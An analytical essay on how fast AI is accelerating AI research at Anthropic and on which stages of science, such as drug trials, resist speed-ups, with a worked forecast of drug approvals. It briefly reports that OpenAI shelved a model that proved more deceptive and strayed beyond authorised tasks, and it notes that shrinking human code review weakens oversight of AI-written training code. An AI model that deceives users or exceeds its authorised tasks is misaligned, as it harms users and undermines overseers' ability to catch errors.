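METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores. All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train models on, so progress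 on open-ended work may have sped up less.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

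*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Some stage is always the slowest, so this must mean that METR saw none that would soon stop the pace from rising. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers.

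### What eight times as much code implies

In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the researcher uplift at Anthropic, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. He used one published figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

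Suppose first that researchers' work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, so each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, discussion and writing. If coding became instantaneous, researchers could spend the whole week on the other work instead of half of it. They would do twice as much research and need twice as much code. Amdahl's ceiling would therefore limit the increase in code output to a doubling, but code output rose eightfold. So either the other work is not a strict bottleneck, or researchers produce a great deal of code that their research doesn't need.

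Kwa mostly pursues the first possibility. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics with an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output is

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding used to take. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code rises by a factor of M, the uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or 2.83.

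The answer depends surprisingly little on the elasticity. The first row below applies Kwa's equations to Demirer and colleagues' elasticity estimate, and the other rows are Kwa's own.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 |
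| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

When the elasticity is low, researchers move most of their time from coding to other work. They can still produce eight times as much code only if coding has become enormously faster, which frees nearly all their former coding time. Kwa finds the top rows implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

That conflicts with the estimate of 0.25 from GitHub. The two figures measure different things, since one compares coding with all of a researcher's other activities and the other compares AI's output with human effort at the next stage. They may also conflict because lines of code can multiply without much effect on the final product. Developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines but made only 1.3 times as many releases.

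Kwa adjusts for the possibility that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. At the central value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be 4.4 times instead of 8. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

Researchers may also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a statistical analysis for a single check. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as handwritten code, and half of the output left after adjusting for length is useless, then real output would have risen by a factor of 2.2 and the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be only 1.5.

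Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, while AI was already writing most of it. The argument is weaker against the possibility that much of the extra code is useless, since people might well produce more useless code as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

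### From researchers to overall progress

Even a researcher who works 2.83 times as fast doesn't make the laboratory's models improve 2.83 times as fast, because ideas need testing on computers. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 raises progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling progress would take an uplift of 3.5.

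Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling of overall progress to the labour uplift behind it, and gets a much larger number. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the labour uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

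The two estimates cover different months, and Kwa's leaves out any help with work other than coding. Both also depend on exponents that are closer to educated guesses than to measurements. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress would take an uplift of 2.7 if labour's exponent were 0.7, and 5.7 if it were 0.4. No single figure for researcher uplift therefore deserves much weight yet.

### Choosing the experiments

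If writing code is now fast, deciding what to test could be the slow part. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses what to test on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or adjusting an already trained model. The AI being tested describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A separate AI, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

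Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a system with that advantage would need about 17.

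The efficiency with which the best models reach a good answer has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

Choosing experiments used to be human-paced because only people could do it, but on problems like these it no longer has to be. Choosing them better also shortens the stage of running them, which eases the shortage of computing power. A laboratory that needs half as many experiments gets the same benefit as one that runs them twice as fast.

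But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem in advance and designed the tasks to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. Deciding which problem is worth months of work is a different skill. *rTaste* (2026) describes a closer test of that skill, in which AI agents start from a published paper and choose what to investigate. Until AI does this reliably, the choice of research direction remains human-paced. It may not take much time, though, because a research director can make a good choice in an afternoon that keeps thousands of chips running for weeks.

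### Computing power and training runs

A shortage of chips slows AI research much as a shortage of incubators slows biology. The wait isn't human-paced in itself, because faster computation would shorten it. Getting more chips is partly human-paced, because people have to build factories, data centres and power lines and get permits for them.

Training a large model can take months. Meta reported that the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, needed 30.84 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips, which comes to at least 78 days. Doubling the number of chips would not have halved the training time, because each training step starts from the result of the last, and extra chips mainly allow the model to process more data in each step.

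Researchers at OpenAI measured the limit in 2018. If a step processes B units of data, the number of steps needed is roughly

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where S_min is the smallest possible number of steps and B_crit depends on the task. When B equals B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. Doubling both B and the number of chips cuts that to 1.5 times the minimum. The run finishes 25% sooner but uses 50% more computing power, and no number of chips can make it more than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's sequential part in another form. Unlike the growth of a cell, however, each step gets shorter when engineers build faster chips or find a better method.

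Researchers avoid many long runs by testing ideas on small models first. Like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, a small model's result comes early but may not hold for the large model. Extra chips help because researchers can run many small experiments at once. But as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

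Computing power could also account for some of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. When Tadepalli counts the growth in computing power separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46.

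The dispute depends on how much Anthropic increased its computing power for experiments. METR found that training compute did not grow faster. That finding doesn't settle the question, because a company can increase its computing power for experiments without using more to train its final models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how laboratories allocate their computing power, which would make such disputes easier to resolve.

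### Reading the code

Code review is human-paced when people do it, because a person can read only so many lines in a day. At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After developers adopted AI, the average review of their work took only about 12% longer, even though the queue formula would predict long backlogs.

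The company avoided a backlog by having people review less. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without commenting.

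There is less review elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of accepted changes by people working with AI in open-source projects received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it. That gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes. Comments per line fell for both kinds of change.

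Unlike a drug company, which can't skip its ethics board, a software company can drop human review because no law requires it, so review does little to limit the pace of AI research. The harm from dropping it may take a long time to appear. An error in the code that scores an experiment can make a bad idea look good without crashing anything, and nobody would have a reason to reverse the change. If AI writes the code that trains its successor, people who have stopped reading that code also have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

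### Safety testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether it stays within the tasks they authorise. Computers can run many of these tests in hours. People take longer to design new tests, read the transcripts, argue about what a strange result means and decide whether to release the model. Pre-release testing is therefore largely human-paced, but the developer mostly chooses how long it lasts.

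OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and changes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given testers only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testing for only a few days would have missed them.

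Tests can still stop a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a new model. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

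As AI speeds up other work, any stage it doesn't speed up takes a larger share of the schedule. Testing is one such stage, so managers who want a faster release have more reason to cut the tests.

Testing before release, however, may not slow research at all. A company's own staff can use a new model while it is still being tested for public release, and Kwa's account of Anthropic's code output assumes that they do. A longer test period would then delay customers, but it would slow the company's work on its next model only if the company or a regulator required the tests before employees could use the new one.

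Outside checks face a similar timing problem. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That conclusion came 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

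## What do the slow stages imply for forecasts of scientific progress?

AI research has sped up partly because few of its stages depend on patients or living tissue. Most sciences have more such stages. Forecasters who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about how fast medicine will progress, because they make different assumptions about the stages that AI does not speed up.

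### A century of biology in a decade

In 2024, Amodei forecast that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often tools such as gene editing or better microscopes. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, many of which could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes that talent is scarcer than experiments, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often.

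He is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on earlier ones. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10, because he thinks most of the discoveries are independent and can proceed in parallel. His forecast is therefore compatible with slow stages as long as few of them have to follow one another. Five two-year experiments that must run in sequence take ten years, even if many others run in parallel.

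CRISPR also shows a weakness in the argument. Better thinking might have produced the tool years earlier, but regulators did not approve the first medicine based on it until 2023, 11 years after researchers showed that it could edit genes.

Even a century of progress might not achieve everything on Amodei's list. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, and the 95% reduction he considers possible would take 148 years.

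### What Amodei has said since

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei kept the same definition of powerful AI. That February, he told Patel that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval pipeline could process them.

In September, after Anthropic's Claude found what may be a new gene-editing mechanism, the company's CEO again predicted cures for most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. He made this conditional on AI being usable at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

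In November, Amodei told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. Amodei's claim is stronger than the predictions in the essay, which were that treatment for heart disease would improve, some rare cancers would persist, and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. Making a disease a relic also requires getting treatments to nearly everyone who needs them.

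Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* cites missing data as one reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress. AlphaFold learned from existing data, which Duraisamy guesses took 100,000 PhD-years to produce. Cancer researchers have no comparable dataset, and some of the data they need can be collected only as fast as living things age.

Constantin also reports that Anthropic's founders told investors their AI can cut the writing of clinical trial reports from months to minutes. That would shorten a 14-year programme by only a few months.

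### A tenfold limit from a tenth of the work

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a figure close to Amodei's from a model of human effort. The model divides a project into E decisions. AI can handle the routine ones, but for a fraction ν (nu) of them a person has to specify what is wanted. People also check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces. Total human effort H is

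H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing. Better AI makes the sum in brackets smaller, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. Effort stops growing with the size of the project only if all four terms are zero.

Liang supposes that 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the one before. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to tenfold. Liang presents this as an explanation of Amodei's timeline, but it isn't independent evidence, because nobody measured the 10%. The limit would be twentyfold if the share were 5%, and fivefold if it were 20%. Reaching the limit would require the routine work to take no time. With the tenfold speed-up of routine work that Liang considers plausible, science would move 5.3 times as fast, and a century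 of progress would take 19 years.

The model covers only thinking. Liang treats experiments, trials and approvals as additional delays, so drug development could be much slower than the model implies. But Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of sequential insights in a few days. The 10% is therefore a firm limit only while people supply the insights. AI already matches or beats experts at choosing experiments on some AI research tasks, though it may be much further from choosing good questions in biology.

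### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could make things worse by speeding up the wrong stage. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or declined. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as those from earlier ones. The share of prizewinning work that was less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015.

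They compare the situation to a government adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the delay. The toll booth represents scientists' attention. When more papers appear than anyone can read, researchers keep citing the famous ones and overlook new ideas. Errors also build up because peer reviewers rarely examine code. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

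These figures are good evidence that the number of papers is a poor measure of progress, but weaker evidence that extra papers cause the slowdown. Problems may also have become harder, though Narayanan and Kapoor think that is at best a partial explanation. The argument also matters less for a drug or an algorithm, which people can use even if most of the field hasn't read about it. AI could reduce the demands on researchers' attention and catch errors if it reads and checks papers well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it could help find errors if journals and funders reward that work.

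In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they give AI more credit than before, calling it transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects, and they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, forecasts should depend more on institutional reform than on the next model's test scores.

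### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes how AI could outperform the best people at every cognitive task within a few years. Its forecasters first estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without help from AI or extra computing power, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI. Their median estimates were 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to a vastly better researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence. They expected AI to make the work 5, 25 and 250 times faster at the start of these three stages. If each speed-up stayed constant until the next milestone, the 117 years of work would take 22 months.

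*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a blog post from April 2025, objected that such speed-ups require AI to accelerate nearly every activity in AI research. In a reply to a comment, its author imagined 200 activities, ten of which AI hardly helps with. If those ten make up 1% of the work, progress can speed up at most 100-fold.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the scenario defines its milestones more broadly. Its superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as people at every activity and works 30 times as fast. The ten slow activities would therefore speed up 30-fold too, and the ceiling would rise to 3,000. Any tighter limit would have to come from something other than human labour, such as computing power.

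*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdraws the objection but adds that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. The blogger still doubts that AI will improve quickly at messy tasks, or that such speed-ups are possible with limited computing power, data and human experts.

Greenblatt's reply is sound for human work, but an AI defined as better than people would still have to wait for physical processes. The scenario's highest speed-up is 2,000, which would fit a year's work into less than four and a half hours. If each year of work included one day of unavoidable waiting, the speed-up could not exceed 365. That would still be extraordinary, so the objection limits the most extreme figures but doesn't rule out very fast AI research.

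### Could AI remove the slow stages?

Estimates of the maximum speedup based on Amdahl's law usually use each stage's share of time in research as people do it today. But besides speeding up the other stages, AI could make a slow stage unnecessary or take over the human part of it. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes to stages that AI doesn't accelerate, so the project can become at most 1.25 times as fast. If half of that 80% is spent waiting for committees, and the committees use AI to eliminate the wait, the maximum rises to 2.5 times.

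Research has already dropped or reduced some stages in this way. Cheap DNA sequencing meant that researchers no longer had to guess which genes to examine, and referees can skip most of the work of checking correctness when a computer has checked the proof. The software company that doubled its output had people review a smaller share of its code.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for more caution, because programming libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research with only marginal gains in the pace of progress. Epoch AI also examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. But most of the earlier libraries and equipment left a researcher in charge of the remaining steps, so we can't infer from them what would happen if AI took over nearly all the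 human work. In Benjamin Jones's model, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over more than half of human research tasks.

The objection therefore holds for stages that consist of human work, queues or rules, but it is much weaker for fixed natural durations. Forecasters can account for this difference by basing their forecasts on the causes of delay rather than on a single figure for the "slow share".

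### Could new checks cancel the gain?

AI can also add stages, such as human checks of its work. If it gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Liang calculates that, at this reliability, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps, or about 45 times per 1,000 steps, to keep each stretch between checks 80% likely to be free of errors.

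If the AI does ten times as many steps, or 10,000, people have to make 450 checks, but only 45 if it also makes errors a tenth as often. The added checking cancels the gain only if output grows much faster than reliability. In software and mathematics, computers can do many of these checks. In medicine, the final check is a trial in patients, so Amodei's jammed pipeline is a real possibility even if his other predictions come true.

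### A procedure for a forecast

A forecaster can allow for both possibilities by working through a project stage by stage:

1. List every stage up to the result that counts, such as an approved drug, including any new checks.
2. Give each stage a duration and a reason for it: hands-on work, a queue, a rule or a fixed natural duration.
3. Mark the stages that can overlap, and add up only the longest path.
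4. Apply AI speed-ups to the work AI can do. Enter each redesign separately, with the date by which it has to be in place.
5. Add the time that failed and repeated attempts take.

The example below is a programme for a common chronic disease that starts looking for a drug in January 2027. Patients take the drug for six months in Phase II and a year in Phase III. All durations are assumed and are given in months.

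| Stage | Main reasons for its length | Today's methods | Faster discovery | Redesigned trials and review too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for target and molecule | Hands-on work, cell tests | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Animal and safety tests | Fixed natural duration | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Phase I, with site start-up | Queues, gradual dosing | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Pause for decisions and funding | Human work, queues | 6 | 6 | 2 |
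| Phase II, with site start-up | Recruitment, treatment | 31 | 31 | 14 |
| Pause for decisions and funding | Human work, queues | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Phase III, with site start-up | Recruitment, treatment | 39 | 39 | 21 |
| Application and review | Hands-on work, rules | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Total | | 168 | 132 | 78 |

The first total is 14 years, including nine from the start of Phase I. This is realistic given the figures OpenAI cites, which are a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and 12 to 15 years for the whole path.

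In the redesigned case, hospitals prepare for each later trial while the previous one is running, recruitment takes half as long, data cleaning takes one month instead of three, and the regulator reviews data as they arrive. The treatment periods don't change.

If a candidate from the first attempt succeeds, approval comes in January 2041 with today's methods, January 2038 with faster discovery, and July 2033 with both faster discovery and redesigned trials. Without redesigned trials, an AI that found the molecule instantly would bring approval forward by only one more year, to January 2037.

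### Adding failure

Most first attempts don't succeed. OpenAI puts the share of drugs entering Phase I that reach approval at 7.9%. Suppose the company tests three candidates at once and has three more ready if they all fail. The chance that at least one of the first three succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.079)³ = 22%

The company needs three rounds before its chance of success passes one half. If all the failures in a round are clear by the end of Phase II, each failed round takes 50 months with ordinary trials and 25 with redesigned ones.

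In the case with higher success rates, a candidate entering Phase I has a 32% chance of approval if AI raises the pass rates to 80% in Phase I, 58% in Phase II and 75% in Phase III, and regulators approve 91% of applications. One round of three candidates then has a 68% chance of producing at least one approved drug.

| Case | Rounds for a better-than-even chance | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
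| Today's methods | 3 | 268 | May 2049 |
| Faster discovery only | 3 | 232 | May 2046 |
| Redesigned trials and review too | 3 | 128 | September 2037 |
| Higher success rates too | 1 | 78 | July 2033 |

Faster discovery saves three years, redesigning the trials saves nearly nine more, and higher success rates save another four. How much each change saves depends on the order, though. If success rates had risen before the trials were redesigned, the higher rates would have saved more than eight years and the redesign four and a half.

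These dates are optimistic because some candidates fail in Phase III, which adds delays, and because three drugs based on the same theory of a disease tend to fail together. But the dates could also be too late. A drug with a very large effect might need a shorter trial, as Amodei expects, and drugs already in trials in January 2027 will be partway through testing.

The redesigns would have to come soon. In the fastest case, the drug enters its first human trial in January 2029 and Phase III in April 2031, so a trial reform adopted in 2032 would be too late to help that drug. Only the last of the four cases produces a drug within the decade that Amodei gave investors, and patients would still have to receive it.

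### The first result and the yearly total

The dates above are for the first success in one programme. The number of drugs that arrive each year follows a different formula:

approvals per year = candidates entering trials per year × share that succeed

If 600 candidates enter Phase I each year, regulators approve about 47 drugs a year at a 7.9% success rate and about 190 at a 32% success rate. The length of the trials doesn't affect either number.

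Shorter trials do cause a temporary surge in approvals. Suppose every candidate that enters trials after a certain date takes 4.5 years instead of nine. Between 4.5 and nine years after that date, approvals of the fast candidates overlap with those of the last slow ones, and the yearly total doubles to about 95. Then it falls back to 47, unless companies use the freed trial sites to test more candidates. Without those extra candidates, a forecast extrapolated from the surge would be far too high.

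More candidates can bring the first success forward. With 30 independent candidates in the first round instead of three, the chance of at least one success rises from 22% to 92%, even at today's success rate. With redesigned trials, the likely date of the first approval would then move from September 2037 to July 2033. Adding still more candidates would not make it any earlier, because each still has to go through every stage.

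Amodei's 2024 forecast is mostly about the total amount of progress, while his statement to investors is about specific results for particular diseases. AI could multiply the number of new drugs each year without producing one that prevents Alzheimer's, or it could produce that drug in a year when the total hardly changed.

### Events that would change the estimate

The FDA's decision on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, due in March 2027, should change the forecast very little, because one approval isn't enough to tell whether AI raises success rates. Phase II results would be more informative. If the true pass rate for AI-designed drugs were 58% instead of the industry's 29%, forecasters could probably detect the difference from 20 to 25 finished programmes on a list fixed in advance.

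The redesigned case would become more likely if the median recruitment time fell from about 16 months towards eight, if pauses between phases became shorter, or if a regulator accepted an early marker in place of a slow outcome for a common chronic disease. Growing queues at trial sites, or more safety withdrawals after fast reviews, would be reasons to forecast later dates.

For AI research, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* recommends watching how widely AI helps. Even a modest speed-up across a steadily growing range of activities would support the faster forecasts, while a huge speed-up in coding alone, with people supervising as much as before, would count against them. Liang's model could be tested by measuring human hours per project. If projects grew tenfold and the hours barely rose, the proportional relationship would no longer hold.

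The claim that science produces more papers without more progress is the hardest to test quickly. Nobel committees now often wait more than 20 years to recognise a discovery, so we can't use the prizes to judge whether AI led to more breakthroughs in 2027 before the late 2040s.
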